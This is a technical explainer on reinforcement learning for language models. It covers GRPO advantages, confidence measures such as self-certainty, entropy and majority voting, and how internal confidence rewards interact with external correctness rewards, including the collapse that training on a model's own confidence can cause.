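# Combining internal confidence rewards with external correctness rewards in training language models

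## The two kinds of reward and why anyone would combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making the better-scored behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models have relied on it since about 2024 to improve mathematics and programming. The score, called a reward, usually comes from an external checker that compares the model's final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. In 2025 several research groups instead based the reward on the model's own confidence in what it had written. It is still unclear whether one training run can use both rewards without one dominating. Nearly all the evidence comes from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) working on mathematics and code.

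### From a sampled answer to an update

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. To write an answer, the model randomly draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats, so the same problem can yield different answers on different tries. One complete answer is called a rollout. The model, viewed as a rule for producing rollouts, is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

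Training aims to raise the average reward over the policy's rollouts, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$. Nobody can sum over every possible answer to find out which way to move the parameters. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and that identity turns the gradient of $J$ into an average that sampling can estimate:

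$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{rollout})\big]$$

In practice, the training algorithm samples some rollouts and raises the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward. In the formula, $R$ can be any number, regardless of its source, so a confidence score can take the place of a checker.

Estimates of this kind are noisy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, describe the usual remedy, which is to subtract a baseline, a typical reward for the situation, from the reward. The result is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update, which makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

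Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in rollout $i$ then receives the same advantage $A_i$.

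Take a group of eight with two correct rollouts. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages balance the six negative ones exactly. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation, with seven in the denominator in place of eight, which gives 1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect GRPO's estimates.) The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

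| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Total size of the eight advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A lone success gets a very large advantage because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates it. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops the division because it gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the division, rare successes on hard problems count for less, though they may be the most useful thing in the batch.

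Even with the division, the last column peaks at an even split and falls to zero at both ends. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a general bound of the same shape. When rewards take only two values and there is no penalty term, the reward-driven gradient on a problem is at most a constant times the standard deviation of that problem's rewards.

GRPO also limits how far the policy moves. Within one round of updates, clipping removes any further gain from changing a token's probability once it has moved a set amount from its old value, commonly about 20%. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as $\rho - \log\rho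 - 1$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. This estimate is 0 if the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 if training has doubled the token's probability, and 0.31 if training has halved it.

*DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. Several later recipes have no KL penalty, including *Olmo 3* and *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* omits it on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

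### Two sources for the score

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and assigns the reward $r$. In mathematics, the program tests whether the final answer is equivalent to the known one, and in coding, it runs the submission against test cases. *DAPO* scores wrong answers −1, while most papers score them 0. This makes no difference under GRPO, because its formula removes any constant shift or rescaling of the rewards.

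Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, gave the alternative its name, reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF). The objective looks the same as before:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(q,o) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o$ is the rollout, and $u$ is a score computed from the model itself, which replaces the checker's verdict. The paper's method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty, the average divergence of the next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution. It leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged, and in the paper's tests on mathematics it performed nearly as well as GRPO with reference answers.

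Self-certainty is one option among several. Another common ingredient is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid o_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid o_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. With a 90–10 split it is 0.33, and with a 99–1 split it is 0.06. A reward for low entropy therefore encourages the model to concentrate its probability on one token. A third kind of internal reward is based on agreement between answers instead of token probabilities. The model samples several answers, and those that match the most common one get a reward of 1.

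Papers often call confidence rewards "intrinsic". Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that older reinforcement learning used this word for rewards that send a system towards unfamiliar situations. A confidence reward can do the opposite, because it concentrates probability on fewer outputs. The survey's authors also warn against treating a confidence score as the probability that an answer is right. RLIF rests on a weaker hypothesis, that confidence and quality go together often enough for ranking answers within a group by confidence to be useful.

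The KL penalty matters more when no checker grades the answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with four settings of the penalty's weight, $\beta$. Accuracy on a mathematics test stayed between 59.8% and 61.8%, but accuracy on a programming benchmark outside the training data was 8.1% with no penalty and 15.3% with $\beta$ at 0.005.

### Groups without an update

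The first and last rows of the table are the strongest argument for a second reward. When all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, or get 0 by adding a small constant to the denominator. The run has spent compute on eight rollouts, but their rewards don't change the model. If the run includes a KL penalty, that term still pulls the model back towards the reference.

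Groups in which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds are common. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ independent rollouts all fail is $(1-p)^K$. For groups of sixteen, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives this chance as 18.5% at $p = 0.1$ and 2.8% at $p = 0.2$. For groups of eight, it is 43% and 17%. Similarly, if the model solves an easy problem nine times in ten, all eight rollouts in a group will be correct 43% of the time.

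In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these groups in the logs of an ordinary GRPO run with eight rollouts per problem. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups in which every rollout received the same reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Such a rise comes partly from the model improving. In *DAPO*, too, the number of problems with every rollout correct kept growing as the model improved.

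Trainers can reduce the waste without any internal reward. *DAPO* samples extra problems and discards the uniform groups until the batch is full. Adding this step to the rest of its recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, from 42% to 50%. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the trainer still has to generate the rollouts it discards. *DAPO* partly answers this objection by noting that a few very long rollouts often take up most of the generation time, so the extra ones may add little delay.

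However much computation it saves, filtering gets no training signal from a group whose rollouts are all wrong. Losing an all-correct group matters little, but an all-wrong group comes from a problem the model has not yet solved, and a filtered run learns from that problem only once a rollout is correct by chance.

Confidence varies continuously, so an internal reward would almost always break the tie. Eight wrong rollouts would get different scores and the group would produce an update, but that update would favour the most confident wrong answer. This helps only if higher confidence indicates better reasoning even among wrong answers, and the checker can't test that in these groups because it gives every rollout the same score.

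### Labels and coarse scores

Reference answers also cost money. Zhao and colleagues cite expert-written solutions in mathematics, and test suites and execution environments in programming. A checker automates the marking, but the answer key still has to be made. Yang and colleagues stress that every new task needs its own answer or test, and that open-ended tasks may have many valid answers and no key. Even in mathematics, preparing the key takes some work. The *DAPO* developers had a language model rewrite problems so that each answer became an integer, because a checker can misread a more complicated expression.

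According to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), tests for code are often missing or unreliable when the task is to change a whole repository rather than solve a self-contained puzzle. An internal reward requires nothing for each problem beyond the rollouts, so it could let a training run include problems without tests or an answer key alongside those that have them.

The 0/1 score is also coarse. A rollout with one slip in its final line and a rollout of pure nonsense both get 0. To estimate the effect, Yu and colleagues sampled answers to 500 mathematics problems, had a language model split them into steps, and had it judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. In wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were sound but still received a negative advantage. In correct answers, 6.6% of the steps were faulty but still received a positive one. The exact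 figures depend on the judging model, but it is plausible that many steps in wrong answers are sound.

Internal rewards help less with locating errors in a response than their advocates sometimes suggest. Zhao and colleagues describe self-certainty as aware of the reasoning process because it averages over every token. But GRPO uses that average as a single number for the whole rollout and gives every token the same advantage, so the reward does not show which step went wrong. It can still separate rollouts that the checker scores alike, ranking one correct answer above another.

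### The question, and three senses of crowding out

In the paper that introduced Intuitor, Zhao and colleagues used one reward at a time to keep the comparison clean. Under the heading "Combining Reward Signals", they note that the two are not mutually exclusive and suggest either summing them or alternating between them according to whether a problem has a reference answer. Apart from small trials in an appendix, they left combining them to later work.

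The simplest form of the combined reward is $R = r + \lambda u$, where $r$ is the correctness reward, $u$ is the confidence reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight on confidence. Either reward can crowd out the other, which means it dominates the updates so much that the other no longer affects what the model learns. The term "crowding out" covers at least three different failures, each with its own test.

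Under the combined reward, a confident wrong answer can score higher than a correct answer written with less confidence. With a 0/1 checker, this happens whenever $\lambda(u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$ exceeds 1, where $u$ is the confidence score and $\lambda$ is its weight. It cannot happen if $u$ stays between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Self-certainty has no fixed upper limit, so a designer who uses it has to take pairs of rollouts for the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and count how often the wrong one gets the higher combined reward.

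Even when every correct answer earns a higher reward than every wrong one, confidence can account for most of the size of the model's updates. In the earlier group with two correct rollouts out of eight, the checker's rewards have a variance of 0.1875. If the weighted confidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to correctness, they supply about 5% of the variance in the combined reward. In a group where every rollout is wrong, the same scores supply all of it, however small $\lambda$ is.

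The nominal weight is therefore a poor guide to how much each reward contributes. One later method tries to control the contributions directly by normalising each reward separately before adding them. *SCOPE-RL* defines a useful measure, the fraction of problems whose rollouts differ in a given reward. Subtracting this fraction for the checker's reward from the fraction for the summed reward gives the share of problems on which confidence alone sets the direction of the update. In a run with as many uniform groups as Yu and colleagues found, that share could be more than half. Conversely, in groups with mixed results, a small $\lambda$ can leave confidence with no noticeable effect.

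Both rewards can appear to contribute useful signal at step 100 but not at step 1,000. The checker's reward varies less as the model answers more problems correctly on every attempt. The confidence scores may also bunch together, and their relation to correctness can change, because training alters the probabilities that produce them. Measuring at a single step will miss these changes. One way to detect them is to save the model partway through and continue training twice from that point, once with both rewards and once with one removed. If accuracy and variety on new problems change in the same way in both runs, the removed reward had already stopped mattering when the model was saved.

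Training can avoid the first failure by using the correctness reward on labelled problems and the confidence reward on unlabelled ones, since the two rewards then never score the same rollout. The third failure is still possible, because updates from the unlabelled problems change parameters that the model also uses for the labelled ones.

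## Choosing a measure of confidence

A language model outputs token probabilities at every position in an answer, and a confidence reward has to reduce these to one number per rollout. The usual formulas differ in which probabilities they include and how they treat long answers. As a result, two formulas can rank the same pair of rollouts in opposite orders, and under GRPO the choice of formula can determine whether training makes a rollout more or less likely.

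### Measures built from token probabilities

Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution over the vocabulary at position $t$, $o_t$ the token it draws there, $T$ the number of tokens in the rollout and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, introduced self-certainty as a way to pick the best of several sampled answers. Intuitor later used it as a reward:

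$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token probability $1/V$. The score is 0 when all tokens are equally likely. The inner sum weights every token equally, including the many thousands that the model will almost never write.

Token-level entropy instead weights each token by its own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. The reward is the negative average entropy, $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$, with $H_t$ as defined earlier. Since $-H_t = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, U) - \log V$, this reward uses the same divergence as self-certainty with the two distributions swapped, up to a constant.

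Length-normalised log-probability, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(o_t)$, uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled. Some papers call it trajectory-level entropy. Raw sequence probability, $\prod_t p_t(o_t)$, is the product of the same probabilities, with no correction for length. Another option is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists a version that computes this gap only over the final answer.

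Raw probability favours short answers, because every extra token multiplies it by a number that is at most 1. If each token has probability 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens has probability 0.00003 and one of 200 tokens has probability 0.0000000007. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that penalty, but a model can then raise its score by adding predictable text. The 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.105. Adding 100 nearly certain tokens at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.058, even if the added text only repeats what came before. Kang and colleagues plotted several measures against answer length for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All of them favoured longer answers except self-certainty, which was largely unrelated to length.

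*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* points out that the measures also differ in whether they depend directly on which token is drawn. If the model draws a one-in-a-thousand token, the log-probability at that position is −6.9. Self-certainty, entropy and the top-two gap have the same value at that position whichever token is drawn. The draw affects them only at later positions, where the model's distributions depend on the earlier text. A log-probability reward therefore favours likely tokens, while the other three favour text that leaves the model confident about what comes next.

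### A near coin-flip that scores as certain

Because self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, it can give a higher score to a model that is torn between two tokens than to one that is almost certain of its next token. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. At position A, their probabilities are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), so the model is almost certain to write the first token. Position B scores higher, even though its probabilities are (0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001) and the model is almost evenly split between the first two tokens.

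| Measure at one position | Position A | Position B | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 2.42 | B |
| Negative entropy | −0.17 | −0.71 | A |
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | −0.03 | −0.69 | A |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 0.96 | 0.002 | A |

To compute self-certainty, we multiply each probability by 4, take logarithms, average them and change the sign. The logarithms at A are 1.36, −3.22, −3.22 and −3.22, which give a self-certainty of 2.08. At B they are 0.69, 0.69, −5.52 and −5.52, which give 2.42. The unlikely tokens contribute most to both results, and B scores higher because its two unlikely tokens are ten times less likely than those at A.

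In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the favoured token's term has a weight of only 1/100,000 in the average. Its probability still affects self-certainty indirectly. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the total probability of the other tokens falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and if they all shrink in proportion, self-certainty rises by log 50, or about 3.9. Self-certainty and entropy therefore usually agree. They disagree when a few tokens are likely and all the others are very unlikely, for instance when there are two equally good ways to begin a sentence.

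A designer might prefer self-certainty for this reason. A low-entropy reward favours text with one obvious continuation at each point, whereas self-certainty can be high even when several continuations are plausible. But self-certainty can also rise without the model becoming more decisive. At position B, cutting each rare token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about 1.15 to the score, but the two leading tokens remain equally likely. Anyone training on self-certainty should therefore also log entropy or the top-two gap.

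*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) leaves out the tail by averaging the negative log-probabilities of only the $k$ likeliest tokens. With $k = 2$, position A scores 2.32 and position B scores 0.70, which is the intuitive order. With $k = 4$, the formula covers the example's whole vocabulary and ranks B first, as self-certainty does.

### Agreement among sampled answers

A designer can also measure confidence by counting answers instead of using token probabilities. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, treats the most common final answer in a group of rollouts as the label and rewards the rollouts that match it. Papers call this majority voting, but as Zhao and colleagues note, the usual rule is a plurality, so the most frequent answer wins even with less than half the votes.

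Suppose three rollouts out of eight answer 42, two answer 40 and the other three each give a different number. Under the vote, the 42s get an advantage of 1.29 and the rest get −0.77. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a softer version as a baseline in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarding each rollout with the share of the group that gave the same answer. The advantages are then 1.15 for the 42s, 0 for the 40s and −1.15 for the rest, so the second most common answer is no longer penalised. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the hard vote because it reduces a whole distribution of answers to one label, and because the correct answer to a difficult problem is often not the most frequent.

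Voting amplifies the model's existing tendency. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, a majority vote among seven rollouts picks the right answer 71% of the time. If the percentages are swapped, the vote picks the right answer only 29% of the time. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the vote as reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority.

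In a run that also has a checker, the hard vote suits problems without labels but is a poor choice for labelled ones. If the most common answer to a labelled problem is right, the vote gives exactly the same rewards as the checker, but if that answer is wrong, the vote rewards it and gives 0 to any correct answers. The vote also can't rank one correct answer above another.

Voting also requires final answers that a program can extract and compare. This is harder when the answers are code, because two correct programs can look quite different, and comparing what they do generally means running them. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* extends voting to free text by minimising semantic entropy, which measures how widely a group's answers spread over different meanings. Each rollout's reward is the share of answers in the group that have the same meaning as its own. Without labels, this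 raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* that the method needs a second model to judge which answers mean the same thing.

### The assumption that confidence goes with correctness

All of these rewards assume that a model's more confident answers are more often right. Agarwal and colleagues state the condition openly: the model has to be reasonably capable at the task already. A short calculation makes the assumption more exact. He and colleagues start from the known solution to a reward objective with a KL penalty, in which training reweights the reference model's rollouts:

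$$\pi^*(o \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, e^{u(q,o)/\beta}$$

If $u/\beta$ is small, this reweighting changes accuracy on problem $q$ by approximately $\text{Cov}(u, r)/\beta$, where the covariance between confidence $u$ and correctness $r$ is taken over the model's rollouts for that problem. Accuracy rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative. If the model never solves a problem, $r$ is always 0, so the covariance is also 0. Rewarding confidence on that problem can help only indirectly, through parameters that the model also uses on other problems. The formula is only a guide because real updates change these shared parameters.

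Confidence has to covary with correctness within each problem. A model might be more confident on easy problems than on hard ones, but equally confident in its right and wrong answers to each problem. Its confidence would then correlate well with correctness over a whole test set, but the confidence reward would provide no useful signal in GRPO, which subtracts each problem's mean reward.

Kang and colleagues sampled 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without further training, to each problem in a set of competition problems of similar difficulty. Correct answers had higher self-certainty on average than wrong ones. Perplexity, which ranks answers by length-normalised log-probability, did not clearly separate the two, and it gave high confidence to responses that never reached an answer. The comparison pools different problems, so differences between the problems could explain some of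 the separation.

The selection experiments are better evidence, because they compare answers to the same problem. On the MATH test set, the model scored 48.0% when it generated one answer by always taking the most likely token. Choosing the most self-certain of 64 sampled answers raised this to 56.7%, while a plain vote among the 64 reached 63.4%. On a newer set of mathematics problems, self-certainty was the only measure for which accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew to 32 and 64. With the other measures, accuracy levelled off or fell after 16.

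Confidence still improved the vote slightly. When Kang and colleagues gave more votes to answers with a higher self-certainty rank, accuracy on MATH rose from 63.4% to 64.1%. But when they chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty, accuracy fell to 32.9%. A single confident rollout can give a rare answer a high average, while a common answer's average stays close to the middle. For this model, agreement was the stronger sign of correctness, and high confidence in a rare answer was often misleading.

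The result may depend on where in an answer the designer measures confidence. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) used self-certainty to choose each reasoning step instead of choosing among finished answers. With 2, 4 or 8 samples, this matched or beat voting in several tests on Qwen and Llama models. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response and hardly at all in the early ones. Averaging confidence over a long answer therefore mixes a useful signal with a lot of noise.

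Designers can check this on their own model by sampling rollouts for a few hundred labelled problems, keeping the groups with both right and wrong answers, and counting how often each measure ranks a right answer above a wrong one. A measure that does so only half the time is no better than chance and is useless as a reward. The assumption that confident answers are more likely to be right fails on some tasks. Agarwal and colleagues tried to predict individual people's value judgements, where a confident answer is not especially likely to be a good one, and entropy training did not improve the results.

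### Intuitor's results

Zhao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each update used 128 problems with seven rollouts apiece, so the whole run was a single pass of 58 updates. The comparison run with correctness rewards had the same settings. A third run of the 3-billion model used the vote. The scores for that model, in per cent:

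| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correctness | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH500 of competition problems. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a given program's output. On MATH500, the 2.4-point gap between self-certainty and correctness is 12 problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Doubling the number of rollouts from seven to fourteen raised the self-certainty run's score to 64.4%, so this setting mattered at least as much as the choice of reward.

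The code results are more surprising, because none of these runs trained on code. Examples in the paper suggest one reason. The untrained model often returned the prompt's placeholder line instead of a program, and the model trained on correctness sometimes did the same or refused to answer. The model trained on self-certainty usually explained its approach and then wrote the program. Zhao and colleagues think rewarding confidence encourages explanations that make the model surer of what it writes next. Part of the gain probably came from the model just learning to respond to the prompt properly. The earlier comparison of penalty weights showed that the gain also depended on the KL penalty.

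Self-certainty also raised accuracy faster early in training. After ten updates, the 3-billion model had reached 61.8% on MATH500 with self-certainty and 59.6% with correctness. The 1.5-billion model, which started at 9.0%, had reached 36.8% and 29.6%, respectively. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a continuous score covering every token guides early learning better than a single 0 or 1. A simpler explanation is that correctness rewards produce no update when every answer in a group gets the same score. If the smaller model solves 9% of the training problems on average, at least half of its groups of seven will contain no correct answer, and only self-certainty produces an update from those.

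The 3-billion-parameter model's early lead with self-certainty did not last. Its MATH500 score was 61.8% after ten updates and 61.2% at the end of training, while the correctness run gained another four points. Nearly all of the self-certainty run's improvement in mathematics came in the first sixth of training.

Other models gave similar results on mathematics. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the self-certainty and correctness rewards both led to a score of 75.0% on MATH500, although Zhao and colleagues first had to lower the learning rate and simplify the prompt to stop the run from collapsing. With OLMo-2, a fully open model of the same size, self-certainty led to 37.2% and correctness to 37.4%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama base model that could hardly solve any problems before training stayed near zero.

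Wen and colleagues repeated the Intuitor experiment independently. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% on MATH500 when trained with self-certainty and 65.6% with correctness. On LiveCodeBench it scored 14.9% and 12.3%, so the pattern matches the original paper's, with a smaller gap on code. At 7 billion parameters, the two studies report similar LiveCodeBench scores for Intuitor (19.0% and 19.8%), but the correctness run scored 20.0% for Zhao and colleagues and only 7.4% for Wen and colleagues. The advantage on code therefore seems to depend heavily on how well the comparison run went. Wen and colleagues also found that the 3-billion model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 36.9% to 24.5%, a drop not seen in the original paper.

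### Entropy and gradient rewards

Agarwal and colleagues trained models with two entropy rewards under the name EM-RL: the negative sum of the token entropies, and the log-probability of the whole rollout. Averaged over all possible rollouts the two are equal, but they rank individual rollouts differently. Both are sums, so they penalise length, unlike the averaged versions in later papers. Training used 35,000 mathematics prompts and four rollouts per prompt. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model rose from 24.9% to 42.9% with token entropy and 41.6% with log-probability. GRPO rewarded for correct answers reached 42.1%, and the soft vote reached 40.7%.

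Those runs were stopped early based on results on a validation set. If that set had answers, as validation sets normally do, labels helped decide when to stop. Stopping in time matters a great deal when a reward eventually makes the model worse. The gains may also owe little to reinforcement learning. Simply training the model to lower the entropy of its own outputs, with one sample per prompt, reached 40.2%. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten updates. One example can't teach a model much mathematics, so the method must mostly draw out abilities the model already had.

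Prabhudesai and colleagues measured confidence by average token entropy in a method called RENT. They trained on the test problems, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. To check whether the model was only learning to present its answers correctly, they also trained with a reward for format alone. On MATH500, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 76.2% to 77.4% with the format reward and to 82.3% with RENT. On GSM8K, where the model already scored above 90%, RENT did no better than the format reward.

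They also compared measures directly on that model. Over five benchmarks, RENT averaged 57.7%, the vote 55.9% and Intuitor 55.5%. RENT's lead over the vote comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, RENT and the vote are practically level, and Intuitor is about a point behind. With a 3-billion-parameter model, however, Zhao and colleagues found that entropy and self-certainty reached about the same peak accuracy, but accuracy with entropy then fell over a longer run. Peak accuracy gives little reason to prefer one of these measures to another, so the choice should depend more on how each behaves as training continues.

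The newest of these measures, from Wen and colleagues, uses the norm (size) of the gradient for each rollout, which measures how strongly the model's parameters would have to move to make that rollout more likely. A small norm suggests that the rollout already fits the model well, so it earns a high reward. Because the norm shrinks as answers get longer, from about 180 at 250 tokens to 90 at 1,000, they multiply it by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B the method averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 66.5% for Intuitor, but it requires an extra gradient computation for every rollout.

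Wen and colleagues then replace the raw scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 for the worst rollout in the group to 1 for the best. Any confidence measure can be ranked this way. Ranking would give self-certainty the fixed range it lacks, which makes a weight on confidence much easier to set. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so eight rollouts with almost identical confidence are spread as widely as eight with very different confidence.

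## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its own confidence

Confidence rewards usually improve a model for a while and then make it worse. They raise the probability of the outputs that were already most likely, which helps as long as those outputs are mostly right. In longer runs, the reward tends to keep rising while accuracy falls, sometimes to zero. This happens partly because of the mathematics of the reward and partly because a model can become more confident in ways unrelated to solving the problem.

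### How one answer takes over

The mathematics is simplest for the vote. He and colleagues apply the reweighting formula given earlier, which multiplies each rollout's probability by $e^{u/\beta}$ before rescaling. Rollouts with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ and the others gain nothing. If the majority answer has total probability $p$, one full step changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

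In other words, each step multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. Take $\beta = 1$ and a model that gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 35% of the time:

| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

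The correct answer almost disappears, even though it started only five percentage points behind. This effect is called sharpening. A real update covers only part of the distance to $p'$. If each update covers a tenth of that distance, the first raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.42, and reaching 0.93 takes about 40 updates.

He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the most common answer stays the same throughout training and every update moves $p$ at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the way to $p'$. In their main text, they assume only that $p$ rises at each update, which isn't enough because the rises could shrink so quickly that $p$ levels off at, say, 0.7. Under the two stronger conditions, the combined share of all other answers shrinks geometrically. When $p$ is close to 1, each update multiplies that share by about $1 - \eta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$. For $\beta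 = 1$, this factor is 0.37 when $\eta = 1$ and 0.94 when $\eta = 0.1$.

To check the first assumption, He and colleagues trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The most common answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% in 50 updates. So even an answer that the model rarely gives can take over if every other answer is rarer. Ordinary runs use far fewer rollouts, which makes the vote noisier. In the example above, the correct answer would get more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of groups of eight, so some early updates would push the model toward the correct answer. The theorem therefore fits best where one answer has a clear lead.

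The proof also restarts the formula from the current model at each step, which a KL penalty tied to a frozen copy of the starting model would not allow. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.64, and the objective would not favor raising it further. But this protection is weak at the settings people use. Intuitor's $\beta$ of 0.005 lets the odds of the wrong answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$. Keeping its probability below 0.9 would take a $\beta$ of about 0.38, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes that figure rough.

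Other confidence rewards also sharpen the model's distribution, and some sharpen it further. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole rollout, the factor $e^{u/\beta}$ equals the rollout's probability raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a full step squares every probability before rescaling. Three rollouts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Repeated steps concentrate the probability on a single exact rollout. In theory, the majority vote narrows the distribution less, because it leaves the relative probabilities of all the rollouts that reach the majority answer unchanged, so the model could still reach that answer in many ways.

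Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, describe the process token by token. They use a known approximation for how one update changes the entropy $H$ of the model's next-token choices:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\ \Delta\theta_{s,a}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a possible next token, and $\Delta\theta_{s,a}$ is the change in that token's score. Entropy falls when an update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. For a simplified model in which each context has its own parameters, Zhang and colleagues prove that rewards based on self-certainty, token entropy and log-probability all lower entropy.

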